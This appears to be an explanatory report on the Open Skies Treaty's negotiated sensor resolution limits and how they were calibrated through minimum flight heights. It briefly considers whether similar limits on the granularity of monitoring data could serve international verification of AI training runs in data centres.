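# Negotiated sensor resolution limits in the Open Skies Treaty, and whether similar limits could work for monitoring AI facilities

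## What was the Open Skies Treaty, and why does it matter for monitoring AI?

The Treaty on Open Skies is an arms control agreement under which states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph it. Twenty-five states signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, including the United States, Russia and most of the countries that had opposed each other in Cold War Europe. It entered into force on 1 January 2002. The treaty opened each member's entire territory to these flights, and a host could not cite national security to keep aircraft away from a missile base or a capital city. In return, the parties agreed to limit how much detail each kind of camera, heat sensor and radar could capture.

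Earlier agreements limited where inspectors could go. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let Soviet inspectors into the United States, but only at a very small number of sites (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, *Open Skies*, United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2004). Open Skies flights were not limited to particular sites, and trial flights passed over the White House, the launch pads at Cape Canaveral and Russian missile silos.

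The treaty's aims are openness about military activity, help in checking compliance with other arms control agreements, and preventing and managing crises, according to the preamble in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Treaty on Open Skies*. It does not limit any weapons. The parties had made 1,500 observation flights by early October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), a briefing for the US Congress. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia followed in December 2021, on the timetable in the briefing's update, *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021).

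### From Eisenhower's proposal to the treaty

The idea goes back to July 1955, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at a summit in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their military installations from the air. He presented it as a guard against surprise attack and a first step towards disarmament. Reconnaissance satellites did not yet exist, and on-site inspection was politically unacceptable.

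The United States would have gained more from the plan, because the Soviet Union was a closed society, while foreigners could already learn a good deal about the United States. Dunay and colleagues quote an assessment that American nuclear planners at the time lacked accurate and complete data on Soviet targets, which aerial photographs would have supplied. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, told the Supreme Soviet in August 1955 that the plan would achieve little, because both countries were so large that anything could be hidden in them, and because the plan left out forces stationed in other states. Clear and Block (1999), in *The Treaty on Open Skies*, a history from the US defence agency that ran the American flights, give a blunter reason for the Soviet refusal: Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, thought the Americans would use the flights to spy. Dunay and colleagues find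 it plausible that Washington expected the refusal from the start.

The Americans then flew high-altitude U-2 aircraft over the Soviet Union without permission from July 1956 until May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down. The first American reconnaissance satellite programme began that year, and satellites soon gave both superpowers much of what Eisenhower had asked for.

The Soviet Union continued to treat aerial inspection as legalised espionage until 1986, when the chief of its General Staff, at a Stockholm conference on military confidence-building, accepted inspection from the air as well as on the ground. President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in a speech at Texas A&M University on 12 May 1989. He wanted to test Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, and said that Soviet acceptance would "reveal their commitment to change". Bush hardly needed the pictures by then, but the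 Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, had urged him to include the allies on both sides. This made the scheme more valuable, because most of those countries had no satellites and no other way to look for themselves.

Negotiators met in Ottawa in February 1990 and in Budapest that April but failed to agree. Talks resumed in Vienna in November 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved before the second Vienna round. Governments signed the Open Skies Treaty two months after that round. It took almost ten years to enter into force because every state required to accept eight or more flights a year had to ratify it first, and Russia, Belarus and Ukraine did not do so until 2000 and 2001. In the meantime, the signatories made nearly 400 trial flights, and they began regular flights on 1 August 2002.

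### One flight, step by step

If the United States wanted to fly over Russia, the treaty called the United States the observing party and Russia the observed party. The United States had to notify Russia and all the other parties at least 72 hours before its aircraft was due at a Russian point of entry. The notice stated the arrival time, the airfield, the approximate length of the flight, and the name and passport number of everyone on the team, but it did not have to give the route. Russia had 24 hours to acknowledge the notice and could not decline, but it could insist on supplying the aircraft. Diplomats called this the taxi option, and the Soviet military had wanted it because it feared hidden sensors on foreign planes.

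An American aircraft would arrive with covers over its sensors that could be removed only from the outside, so the crew could not take pictures on the way in. Russian officials checked the covers on arrival and then had up to eight hours to inspect the aircraft and its equipment. If they still had doubts, they could ask for a short demonstration flight over a test target. The Americans had 96 hours from the scheduled arrival time to complete the mission, plus another 24 if the Russians had asked for a demonstration.

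Russia learned the route from the mission plan, which the American team handed over at least 24 hours before take-off. Russia then had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, and it could propose changes only if there was bad weather, an unusable airfield or a breach of the treaty's flight rules. Those rules barred the aircraft from circling over one spot or flying so low that a sensor would record finer detail than the agreed limit. If the two sides had not settled the plan within eight hours of Russia receiving it, the Americans could call off the flight without it counting against their annual allowance.

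This warning gave the host time to prepare. The Congressional Research Service notes that 72 hours was long enough to suspend a sensitive exercise. Dunay and colleagues judge that the last 24 hours, once the route was known, were enough to hide movable equipment, though some element of surprise remained. So a photograph of an empty field was weak evidence that a missile launcher had never stood there. Photographs were much better evidence about things that nobody could hide in a day, such as runways, depots, barracks and factories.

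The host normally had two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus one more monitor at each sensor control station. The crew could not transmit any data to the ground during the flight. Flights could cover up to 6,500 kilometres over Russia or 4,900 over the United States, and might take more than one day, with stops for fuel. After landing, both sides watched the crew seal the film in containers. The State Department's *Open Skies Treaty, Typical Observation Mission* (2001) describes what happened next. A laboratory in the host country developed the film within three days, or one in the visitors' country did so within ten, and in either case two officials from the other side were present. The visitors kept the original negative, the host received a copy, and any other treaty member could buy one. The visitors had to leave within 24 hours of finishing the flight.

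### How many flights

Each party had a passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it could make. A state's active quota could not exceed its passive quota, so a government that wanted to fly over others often had to let others fly over it often. The United States had a passive quota of 42, and Russia and Belarus, counted as a single group, also had 42. No state could use more than half of another's passive quota, so the United States could make at most 21 flights a year over Russia and Belarus.

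In practice the numbers were far lower. For the first years the treaty capped every state's obligation at 75 per cent of its quota, or 31 flights out of 42. Under that cap, the first distribution in the Government of Canada's text gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and gave those two countries four over the United States. In total, the other parties took 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, while only Russia and Belarus took any over the United States, whose allies had little reason to photograph it. Members made roughly a hundred flights a year between them from 2009 to 2013, according to *Treaty on Open Skies*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington.

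Quotas and maximum flight distances limited how much imagery a state could collect in a year, but not how much detail each image could show.

### What resolution means

The treaty defines ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects on the ground at which an observer can still tell them apart. A smaller number therefore means a sharper image. When the treaty allows a camera a resolution "no better than" 30 centimetres, it sets a ceiling on sharpness, and a camera that could separate objects 10 centimetres apart would break the rule. The limit was 30 centimetres for photographic and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared line scanners, which record the heat that objects give off, and three metres for synthetic aperture radar, which builds up an image from radio pulses and works at night and through cloud. (How to measure 30 centimetres took the parties some further argument.)

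At a resolution of 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a truck. A tank is about three and a half metres wide, so nearly a dozen 30-centimetre steps fit across it, enough to show a hull and turret rather than a cab and cargo bed. The analyst can also count the tanks in a depot and notice next year that there are more of them. The radio antenna on the turret is only a few centimetres thick, so it blurs into its surroundings, as do any small fittings from which a specialist could identify the crew's radio or sighting equipment.

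Published assessments roughly agree on how much detail the sensors could capture. Dunay and colleagues write that an analyst could use the cameras to find a vehicle and tell whether it was a car, a truck or a tank. Clear and Block note that in American photographs of parked aircraft at 30-centimetre resolution, a viewer can tell the type of aircraft but not the exact make or model, even after enhancement. The Congressional Research Service says the sensors would not reveal sensitive details of items such as electronic equipment. The radar's three-metre resolution was much coarser, enough to identify only large things such as buildings, airfields and ships.

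The exact resolution limit matters because the information in an image does not grow evenly as the image gets sharper. Heric, Lucas and Devine (1996) simulated aircraft imagery at finer and finer resolutions and judged how much each version revealed about the arms and weapons sites the treaty was meant to cover. They found what they called an exponential increase, starting at a resolution of 10 metres. Their analysis was qualitative, so "exponential" is best read as "steep". Even so, the finding explains why negotiators would argue over a few centimetres, since a small change in the limit could make images meant to reassure a neighbour detailed enough to help a weapons designer.

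### The same problem in an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a facility where companies or governments train and run AI models, using many specialised chips and the power supply and cooling they need. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it often lasts weeks or months. During the run, the chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Computing capacity is the number of calculations a set of chips can perform each second. Multiplying this by the time the chips are busy gives a rough measure of how large a training run they could have carried out.

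If governments agreed to limit the largest training runs, or to declare them in advance, each would want evidence that the others were complying. It would need to know roughly how many chips a rival had and what they were running, for instance whether they were training a new model or answering users' questions with an old one. The rival would want to protect its models' weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. It would also want to protect its training methods and data, which are commercial secrets, and its users' private requests, and some of the work may be military. A state that feared exposing this information would refuse monitoring altogether, much as the Soviet Union rejected Eisenhower's proposal.

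Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to show compliance without giving away secrets. Open Skies handled a similar problem by setting the data's level of detail in advance, as a number that every party knew and could check. Monitoring data from a data centre also has a level of detail, usually called its granularity. An agreement could set how often a meter reports, such as once a second or once a month, or whether it covers one chip or a whole building.

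A tank is much bigger than its antenna, so the treaty's negotiators could set a single limit on image sharpness that showed the tank but blurred the antenna. AI monitoring may not have this advantage. A similar limit would work only if some level of detail were enough to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work without revealing the weights, the methods or the users' data.

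## How did negotiators settle what each sensor could see?

NATO governments set out a joint position in a December 1989 paper, which Dunay and colleagues reprint, before the talks opened in Ottawa in February 1990. The paper would have let aircraft carry a wide variety of sensors and banned only devices for intercepting radio and other signals. Each country would fly its own aircraft and decide with its allies who saw the results. By the Budapest round that spring, a Western draft treaty listed the sensors by name: optical cameras, electro-optical cameras (which record light electronically instead of on film), several kinds of infrared sensor, multispectral scanners, spectrometers, synthetic aperture radar, air samplers, gravity meters and magnetometers. Some of these can detect things that no photograph shows, such as traces of gas or dust from a factory (air samplers) or large pieces of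 metal under a roof (magnetometers).

The Soviet delegation would accept only optical cameras until the Budapest talks, where it also accepted radar no sharper than 10 metres. It also wanted the right to close parts of the country to flights for national security reasons. Clear and Block report its argument that simple sensors would intrude less and cost less, and that without such limits Western countries would use their better technology to gather intelligence over the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

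The United States was also worried, because the treaty would open its mainland to extensive aerial inspection for the first time. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies estimated that one Warsaw Pact flight a week, with enough warning, would not put secret programmes at unacceptable risk. By August 1989 the administration had settled on a moderately intrusive scheme. Both superpowers therefore wanted to limit what the other could see, but they disagreed about how strict the limit should be.

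Jack Allentuck's 1993 paper from the US Brookhaven National Laboratory, *Open Skies: Facilitating the Many Dimensions of Transparency*, compares the early proposals with the final limits. The table below uses its figures and adds one from Clear and Block, who report that NATO was asking for 15 centimetres at Budapest. NATO had probably softened its demand by then.

| Sensor | NATO proposal | Soviet proposal | Treaty limit |
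|---|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 7.5 cm, then 15 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Video cameras | Part of a wider electro-optical class | None | 30 cm |
| Infrared line scanners | 50 cm | None | 50 cm |
| Synthetic aperture radar | 3 m | 10 m | 3 m |
| Air samplers, gravity meters, magnetometers | Allowed | None | Excluded |

The Soviet Union got its figure for optical cameras, and NATO got its figures for radar and infrared.

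### Whose aircraft and whose pictures

The dispute over whose aircraft to use began before Open Skies. At the Stockholm conference of 1984 to 1986, the Soviet Union wanted inspectors to fly in the inspected state's aircraft, while NATO wanted them to bring their own. The neutral countries offered theirs as a compromise. The Soviet delegation refused, arguing that an inspecting state could fit its aircraft with equipment to survey installations unrelated to the inspection. The conference left the two states to agree on the aircraft and set no rule for cases where they could not.

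At the Open Skies talks, the same fear motivated the taxi option, the host's right to supply the aircraft. The Americans accepted it in part in November 1991 and in full in January 1992.

The Soviet Union asked for equality "in acquiring and in access to information", so that every party could see what any flight had recorded. The American delegate, John Hawes, rejected this at Budapest because it would encourage countries to improve their camouflage. A country that received pictures of its own territory would learn which of its hiding places had worked. The parties eventually agreed to share the imagery.

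### How radar, infrared and video got in

In August 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze resolved part of the deadlock by agreeing that the sensors should work in all weather. Only radar, among the sensors under discussion, could make images through cloud, so the agreement meant the aircraft would carry radar. The ministers still had to settle how sharp the radar images could be.

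NATO proposed a radar resolution of three metres even though one-metre radars existed. Allentuck explains that Western countries restricted the export of one-metre radars through COCOM, the committee that controlled sales of sensitive technology to communist states. The United States also did not want Russian aircraft using them over North America. The Russians did not want anyone flying over their territory with a radar sharper than 10 metres, but they conceded much more than the Americans did.

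The United States and Russia also measured radar resolution differently. According to the US State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the Americans used the "impulse response" method and the Russians used the "object separation" method, which measures how far apart two reflectors must be to show up separately. The treaty gives the limit both ways, as three metres by the American method and five by the Russian.

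Negotiators had still not settled the question of sensors by Christmas 1991. Western states pressed for infrared because cameras get little light during the short, dim winter days of the far north, and Russia agreed. According to the State Department's analysis, the parties chose line scanners over other infrared sensors because more sophisticated types might have raised problems of technology transfer. A country that put its best infrared equipment on an Open Skies aircraft would have had to let foreign inspectors examine it.

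Russia also won a delay in the use of infrared scanners. Until the end of the third year after the year the treaty entered into force, which turned out to be 2005, nobody could use one unless both the observing and the observed party agreed. A scanner that could not easily be removed from the aircraft had to stay covered. During the same period, a host that supplied the aircraft could meet its obligations with one panoramic camera or a pair of framing cameras.

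The negotiators also disagreed over whether to allow electro-optical sensors as a general category. Russia objected because it was behind in the technology. The United States had used such sensors on satellites since the 1970s, while most Soviet and then Russian imaging satellites still carried film. The negotiators settled on "video cameras with real-time display" instead. A video camera is an electro-optical device, and Western governments accepted the narrower term because it left room to admit other electronic cameras later.

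The treaty's formal procedure for such changes was fairly easy. The Open Skies Consultative Commission, a Vienna body that included every party, could add a category of sensor or improve an existing one by consensus, so any government could block a change. These decisions did not count as amendments, so parliaments did not have to ratify them.

### What each limit was for

The limits in the table above come from Article IV of the treaty, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. According to the State Department's analysis, they were meant to keep any party from using sensors powerful enough to collect "overly intrusive data", and to set the sensor performance a host had to provide if it insisted on supplying the aircraft.

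The second reason matters because of the taxi option, under which the host supplied the aircraft. Without a minimum standard, a host could have met its obligations with a poor camera that showed very little. The host therefore had to provide every category of sensor at the full permitted capability, except that its radar could have a resolution as coarse as six metres by the Russian method, rather than the five-metre limit. Visitors who brought their own aircraft could carry fewer or weaker sensors.

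The 30-centimetre figure predates Open Skies. A Swedish officer told Dunay and colleagues that negotiators at the East–West talks on troop reductions in 1984 and 1985 had considered it adequate for aerial inspection. Those negotiators were using the ordinary photographic measure of resolution, by which the limit adopted in Open Skies is about 60 centimetres.

A table that Dunay and colleagues reprint, with origins in the 1950s, shows how much detail photo analysts need for different tasks. By the ordinary measure of resolution, an analyst needs 60 centimetres to tell a vehicle's general type, 30 centimetres to identify the model, and six centimetres to describe details of its parts, such as the calibre of a tank's gun. The treaty limit equals 60 centimetres by this measure, so it is just sharp enough for analysts to recognise a tank, but ten times too coarse for them to describe its parts.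 If NATO's demand for 15 centimetres used the treaty's measure, it equalled 30 centimetres by the ordinary one and would have let analysts identify the model as well.

The same picture reveals more about some objects than others. At a resolution of 60 centimetres, an analyst can identify the type of an aircraft, surface ship or missile site. Describing a ship or missile site requires 30 centimetres, and describing an aircraft requires 15. Allentuck notes that an analyst could tell an American M1 tank from the older M60 because they differ a good deal in size and shape. Many Russian tanks are too similar to tell apart, as are different kinds of armoured personnel carriers and artillery pieces. A single limit for all countries therefore hid more about the Russian tank force than about the American one.

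A good analyst can also learn more than the resolution suggests. Open Skies crews normally take photographs that overlap by 60 per cent, so each point on the ground appears in at least two of them from different angles. An analyst who views a pair through a stereoscope sees the scene in depth and can measure the height of a building or vehicle. Article IV does not forbid this technique, which helps distinguish objects that look similar from directly above.

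A photograph can show forty trucks in a depot, and an infrared line scanner, which records heat, can also show which of them have been running. Dunay and colleagues say that analysts can use heat images to estimate how much fuel is in an aircraft or storage tank and to find signs of industrial activity in a building's temperature. They reproduce a night image of an airport in which one parked aircraft is oddly warm, perhaps because it had recently been in a hangar. The 50-centimetre limit made shapes coarser than in a photograph, but it did not hide whether a factory was working. This may help explain why Russia wanted a delay, although the sources do not give that as its reason.

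Radar had the most modest task, showing large structures and ships when the cameras could not. An analyst could sometimes work out an aircraft's type from its dimensions, but the radar could not reliably detect individual land vehicles, such as tanks and trucks, so finding those required clear skies. Specialists told Dunay and colleagues that a radar would need a resolution of 15 to 20 centimetres to show shapes as sharply as a photograph at 30 to 50 centimetres.

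### Limits other than resolution

A resolution limit would have restricted observation less if an aircraft could carry many cameras or stay over one base all day. Article IV allows one panoramic camera, which sweeps from side to side, one framing camera pointing straight down, and two angled framing cameras, one on each side. Together, the cameras may cover ground up to 50 kilometres to either side of the flight path. The aircraft may also carry one infrared scanner and one radar. The radar may cover only one side of the aircraft at a time, in a strip no more than 25 kilometres wide.

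The 50-kilometre allowance was more than the cameras could use. The panoramic camera on the American aircraft covered a strip 10 to 23 kilometres wide, depending on altitude, and panoramic cameras reach the full permitted sharpness in only a small part of the picture. Even with a strip 23 kilometres wide, a flight of 6,500 kilometres over Russia would photograph about 150,000 square kilometres, or less than one per cent of the country. Dunay and colleagues conclude that the treaty was much better suited to examining known sites than to searching for unknown ones. Its drafters chose to guarantee each party equal resolution rather than an equal area of coverage.

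Other rules limited what observers could learn about activity over time. For example, an observer could see vehicles outside a barracks but could not wait overhead to see where they went. Besides banning circling, the treaty prohibited a flight's route from crossing the same point more than once, except for take-off, landing and flights over test targets. A state also did not normally have to accept more than one observation flight in any 96-hour period.

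The treaty banned collecting electronic signals, and it also banned carrying any equipment that could collect, process, retransmit or record them, except what the crew needed to fly the aircraft and run the permitted sensors. Intercepted radio traffic can reveal orders and intentions, unlike a photograph of a parked tank. NATO had excluded signals intelligence from the beginning, so this limit caused little argument.

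Crews could watch the images on a screen during the flight to check that the sensors were working, but they were not allowed to transmit the images. Dunay and colleagues explain that this ban was meant to stop anyone from using the flight to aim an attack. At least a day passed between taking a picture and handing it over, and a mobile missile launcher could have moved by then.

The treaty also limited colour. Optical cameras had to use black and white film. Video cameras could record in colour, but not in near-infrared light, which lies just beyond what the eye can see. The designers of an early German Open Skies video system fitted a filter to block it. Near-infrared images show damage to vegetation well, so they can help find recently buried mines.

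Finally, every sensor had to be commercially available to all the parties. This kept the best military equipment off the aircraft and meant that a poorer or less advanced country could, in principle, buy what its neighbours were using. Allentuck describes it as part of an attempt to level the playing field. It also meant that if US export controls barred a company from selling a sensor to Russia, American crews could not use that sensor on an Open Skies flight. Together with the sharing of images, this rule addressed much of the original Soviet complaint about Western technology.

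### The whole territory in return for limited detail

The Soviet draft for the Ottawa conference would have let a state close areas for national security and temporarily close others, including training grounds and space launch sites, for safety. Later the Soviet Union asked that aircraft stay at least 10,000 metres above nuclear power stations, chemical plants and densely populated areas. This would also have limited detail, because a given camera records less detail from higher up. Even the Soviet Union's allies did not support closing areas on security grounds.

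Dunay and colleagues say that Baker and Shevardnadze agreed at Irkutsk in Siberia that the Soviet Union would open its entire territory, including airspace closed to other aircraft, and that in return a host could insist on supplying the aircraft. The dates are unclear. Dunay and colleagues put the Irkutsk meeting in early October 1990 but date the ministers' agreement on sensors to August, and Clear and Block report the Soviet concession on territory only at the Vienna round in November 1991. The ministers may have agreed on the principle in 1990 and left their delegations to write it into the draft when the talks resumed.

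The treaty lets states warn of hazards to aircraft under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, but they cannot use a warning to hide a site. If a planned route crosses hazardous airspace, the host must say what the danger is. It must then coordinate or stop the dangerous activity, or propose another altitude, route or time. Its changes may not prevent the visitors from observing any point in the country. Allentuck gives an eruption of Mount St Helens as an example of a good reason to divert a flight. The only fixed exclusion applies to the flight path, which must stay at least 10 kilometres from the border of a country outside the treaty. NATO's 1989 paper had included full access (Spitzer 2019, *Cooperative transparency*), and negotiators kept it intact.

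By then Western governments had a particular reason to want access to Siberia. Before signing the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet Union had moved some 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces out of the area that treaty covered. The treaty's inspectors could not follow them, and most of its members had no satellites. To look for this equipment, they needed permission to fly east of the Urals and a camera sharp enough to recognise a tank, though not the calibre of its gun. NATO could therefore concede 30 centimetres more easily than if its main purpose had been to study Soviet weapons. The Soviet military, meanwhile, greatly valued being able to fly over the United States.

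Dunay and colleagues call the right to observe any point the essence of the treaty, and say the resolution limits protect the observed state's legitimate interests. But access depended on more than these limits. The exchange they report from Irkutsk was access for control of the aircraft, and the talks stayed stuck for another year even though the Soviet Union had already proposed a 30-centimetre resolution limit for optical cameras. The final breakthrough came after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, when the Soviet delegation began to act as though it would soon be allowed to compromise.

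Hungary and Romania signed their own Open Skies agreement in May 1991, while the larger talks were in recess. It set no maximum resolution or minimum altitude for the sensors. The two countries agreed on a list of permitted sensors and promised to use the same types, with comparable capabilities, and to help each other obtain them. They had less reason to fear each other's technology than the Soviet Union had to fear America's.

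## What did "30 centimetres" mean, and how did it set the height of a flight?

Article II of the treaty, in the Government of Canada's text, defines ground resolution as the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate, but it does not specify which points on the objects to measure between. Suppose two dark planks, each 30 centimetres wide, lie parallel on pale concrete with a 30-centimetre gap between them. If a camera can only just separate them, its resolution is 30 centimetres when measured between the planks' facing edges, or 60 centimetres when measured between their centres.

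The Open Skies Consultative Commission's Decision Number Three of 29 June 1992 equates resolution with "the width of a single bar" in the smallest group of bars that a viewer can separate. The English text is in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen* (2002), an issue of the Dutch government's treaty series. Photo analysts normally use ground resolved distance, which counts one dark bar plus one light space, so the treaty's 30 centimetres equals about 60 centimetres in their terms.

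The single-bar rule was already in Annex D of the treaty that governments signed that March, although Dunay and colleagues present it as a change that came with Decision Number Three. The annex appears in an online copy of the annexes headed *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*. Dunay and colleagues report that many participants were disappointed to learn how much less the pictures would show than they had expected. Anyone who had read only the main articles could easily have missed the rule and expected to identify a vehicle's model, when the pictures would show only its general type.

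The coarser pictures were still useful. Dunay and colleagues print a satellite image of a military depot at Tiraspol in Moldova. Its resolution is more than three times coarser than the treaty limit, but military trucks are recognisable, some of them towing artillery.

Resolution measures whether a viewer can separate two similar things lying close together, not the size of the smallest thing a picture can show. A single narrow object can show up if it contrasts strongly with a plain background. In another of the book's aerial images, each picture element covers about 70 centimetres of ground, yet white lines about 10 centimetres wide on a sports field are partly visible. The 30-centimetre limit therefore made small objects hard to recognise but did not guarantee that they would be invisible.

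### Why a limit on sharpness became a minimum height

A camera's ground resolution depends on the height of the aircraft. The lens and film can separate lines only down to a certain width on the negative, and the higher the aircraft flies, the more ground that width covers. At twice the height, the narrowest bar a viewer can make out on the ground is twice as wide. A camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 2,000 metres would resolve 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres, which is finer than the treaty allows.

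The parties could therefore enforce the limit without altering anyone's camera. They worked out the height above the ground at which each combination of lens, filter and film reached a resolution of 30 centimetres, and prohibited its use below that height, which is called Hmin. A monitor on board could check the height during the flight by reading an altimeter, whereas nobody could judge the sharpness of the film until a laboratory had developed it.

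The heights varied widely. The table gives figures that Dunay and colleagues collected from the 2002 aircraft tests. The Pod Group was ten countries, including Canada, France and Italy, that shared one pod of cameras carried under a C-130 transport aircraft.

| Aircraft | Hmin, vertical camera | Hmin, panoramic camera | Widest strip photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Andover | None carried | 854 m | 12.2 km |
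| United States, OC-135 | 1,456 to 2,104 m | 4,698 to 11,101 m | 23.4 km |
| Pod Group, C-130 | 1,210 to 1,950 m | 3,810 to 5,050 m | 28.0 km |
| Hungary, An-26 | 1,972 to 2,993 m | None carried | 4.4 km |
| Ukraine, An-30 | 1,073 to 2,993 m | None carried | 7.1 km |

Powerful cameras had a high Hmin, which was an advantage in clear weather because the aircraft could photograph a wide strip at the full permitted sharpness. On a cloudy day the crew had to fly below the cloud, where they covered much less ground and had to use coarser-grained film to stay within the limit. Trial crews found that they could not work usefully below about 800 to 1,000 metres, so low cloud could prevent useful photography altogether.

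The parties also used Hmin to set a minimum standard for a host's cameras, because a camera that achieved 30 centimetres only from 300 metres would have covered very little ground. Decision Number Four, also in Tractatenblad, required a host's panoramic camera to achieve 30 centimetres from at least 8,000 metres, with a field of view of at least 93 degrees. Its three framing cameras had to achieve the same resolution from a height between 1,000 and 2,600 metres. Hosts had until the start of 2006 to comply.

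Each sensor on an aircraft had its own minimum height, but the aircraft could fly at only one height at once. Most video cameras had to be much lower than film cameras to resolve 30 centimetres. If a film camera had an Hmin of 3,000 metres and a video camera on the same aircraft had an Hmin of 1,000 metres, the video camera would resolve only about 90 centimetres at 3,000 metres.

### The formula

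To find Hmin, a crew photographed a target of painted bars from a known height, and analysts found the narrowest bars they could separate in the picture. Decision Number Three converts these readings into a minimum height:

Hmin = (1/n) × Σ [ Hi × (La / Li) × (Ka / Ki)^m ]

The sum covers all the test pictures. The notation is from Dunay and colleagues, who changed some of the Commission's subscripts to show which values differ between pictures.

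| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of passes over the target | At least 5 |
| Hi | Height of the aircraft above the ground when it took picture i | Measured, in metres |
| La | Agreed ground resolution | 30 cm |
| Li | Width of the narrowest bar that analysts can separate in picture i | Read from the negative, in cm |
| Ka | Agreed contrast | 0.4 |
| Ki | Contrast of the target as it appears in picture i | Measured from the film |
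| m | Exponent for the effect of contrast | 0.45 |

The first ratio, La/Li, corrects for height. Suppose an aircraft takes a picture from 1,000 metres and analysts can separate bars 25 centimetres wide. The camera is too sharp at that height, so by simple proportion the aircraft would have to climb to 1,000 × 30/25, or 1,200 metres.

The second ratio corrects for contrast. Black bars on white are easier to distinguish than dark grey bars on light grey, so a high-contrast target makes a camera's resolution seem better than it would be over ordinary ground. The treaty requires the target's bars to have a contrast of at least 5 to 1, but sets the 30-centimetre limit for a scene with much lower contrast, about 2.3 to 1. The formula expresses contrast as "modulation", which is (C − 1)/(C + 1), where C is the ratio of the light from the white bars to the light from the black ones. If the two are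 equally bright, the modulation is zero. A ratio of 2.3 to 1 gives 0.4, and 3 to 1 gives 0.5.

If the picture from 1,000 metres showed the target at a modulation of 0.5, the second ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Raised to the power 0.45, it becomes 0.904. The result for that picture is 1,000 × 1.2 × 0.904, or about 1,085 metres. The aircraft may fly 115 metres lower than the 1,200 metres given by simple proportion, because some of the sharpness in the test came from the target's strong contrast. The analysts repeat the calculation for at least four more passes, and the average is the certified Hmin.

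The exponent came from laboratory tests of several camera lenses. When the exponent is 0.45, halving the contrast makes the narrowest readable bar about 37 per cent wider.

The agreed contrast of 0.4 was a compromise. Annex D allowed the Commission to choose any contrast ratio from 1.6 to 1 up to 4 to 1, equivalent to modulations of 0.23 and 0.6. A camera with an Hmin of 1,000 metres at 0.4 would have had an Hmin of about 780 metres at the lowest permitted modulation and 1,200 metres at the highest. A lower value would have favoured observing states and a higher one observed states, though the limit would still have been called 30 centimetres.

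Film does not darken in proportion to the light that reaches it, so technicians had to calibrate it to measure contrast. Before the flight, they exposed a strip of the film to 21 graded amounts of light. They measured how dark each step became and plotted darkness against the logarithm of the exposure. Afterwards they measured the darkness of the images of a large black panel and a large white panel on the target, and used the curve to find the exposure that had produced each one. If the logarithms of the two exposures differed by 0.48, the film had received about three times as much light from the white panel as from the black one, which gives the modulation of 0.5 in the example.

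### Reading the bars

The German target was spray-painted on aluminium sheets that could be folded away. Besides the two contrast panels, it had 19 pairs of black bars on a white background. The widest bars were 50 centimetres wide and the narrowest 6.25. The bars in each pair were about 11 per cent narrower than those in the pair before, so the width halved every six pairs.

For a camera pointing straight down, the aircraft flew directly over the target and parallel to it. For a camera pointing to the side, it flew past at a distance that put the target in the foreground of the picture. The analysts examined the original negative, lit from below, with a magnifier. Ten inspectors from different countries each named the narrowest pair they could tell apart. The organisers dropped the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest, so one inspector with unusually good eyesight or a motive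 to exaggerate had little effect on the result.

Dunay and colleagues reproduce a test image that a German video camera took from 900 metres. The tenth pair of bars is the last one a viewer can separate, which corresponds to a width of 17.7 centimetres. Leaving contrast aside, the aircraft would have had to fly at least about 1,500 metres high for that camera to comply with the 30-centimetre limit.

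They also analysed the same image by computer. Their program simulated how the target would look through cameras of differing sharpness, and adjusted the simulation until it matched the real image. It gave 17.3 centimetres, with a statistical precision of about a millimetre. The program was quicker than ten people with magnifiers and its results were easier to reproduce, but the book recommends using it only alongside the human readings, because the procedure's credibility might have come from the simplicity of reading the bars by eye. An official who distrusted the other side could look at the negative and count the bars without trusting anyone's software.

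### How wrong could the measurement be?

The bar widths on the target limited how precisely the height could be calculated. On the German target, the widths nearest to 30 centimetres were about 31.5 and 28.1. An analyst who moved from one pair of bars to the next changed the calculated height by about 12 per cent. Averaging eight opinions over at least five passes reduced this problem but could not correct a consistent error caused by the target.

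That seems to have happened at a joint test in Fürstenfeldbruck, Bavaria, in August 2001, where a German and a French target gave values of Hmin that differed by 20 per cent. Dunay and colleagues attribute the gap to the different spacing of the bars. Annex D allowed this because the state holding a test supplied the target, and the rules fixed the minimum contrast and the general pattern but not the exact sequence of widths. For a camera with a minimum height of about 1,500 metres, the difference is 300 metres. If the higher figure was correct, an aircraft flying at the lower one would have recorded detail of 25 centimetres. The book recommends that all parties adopt one type of target.

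Haze was harder to deal with. It reduces contrast, which the formula takes into account, but it also scatters light and blurs the image. D. G. Armstrong argued in a 1994 conference paper that the formula might be inadequate for this reason. According to Dunay and colleagues, a later evaluation found that the formula worked well in clear weather, and American test data fitted it.

Haze during the test would make the camera look worse than it was. Hmin would then be set too low, and pictures taken on the next clear day would be sharper than 30 centimetres. To prevent this, Annex D requires clear daytime conditions for the tests unless the parties agree otherwise. Haze during an observation flight does the host no harm, because it only reduces the detail the observing party gets.

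### From minimum height to the altimeter

Hmin is a height above the ground, but a pilot flies by an altimeter, which measures air pressure and converts it to a height above sea level. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) sets out how to convert between the two heights for film and video cameras.

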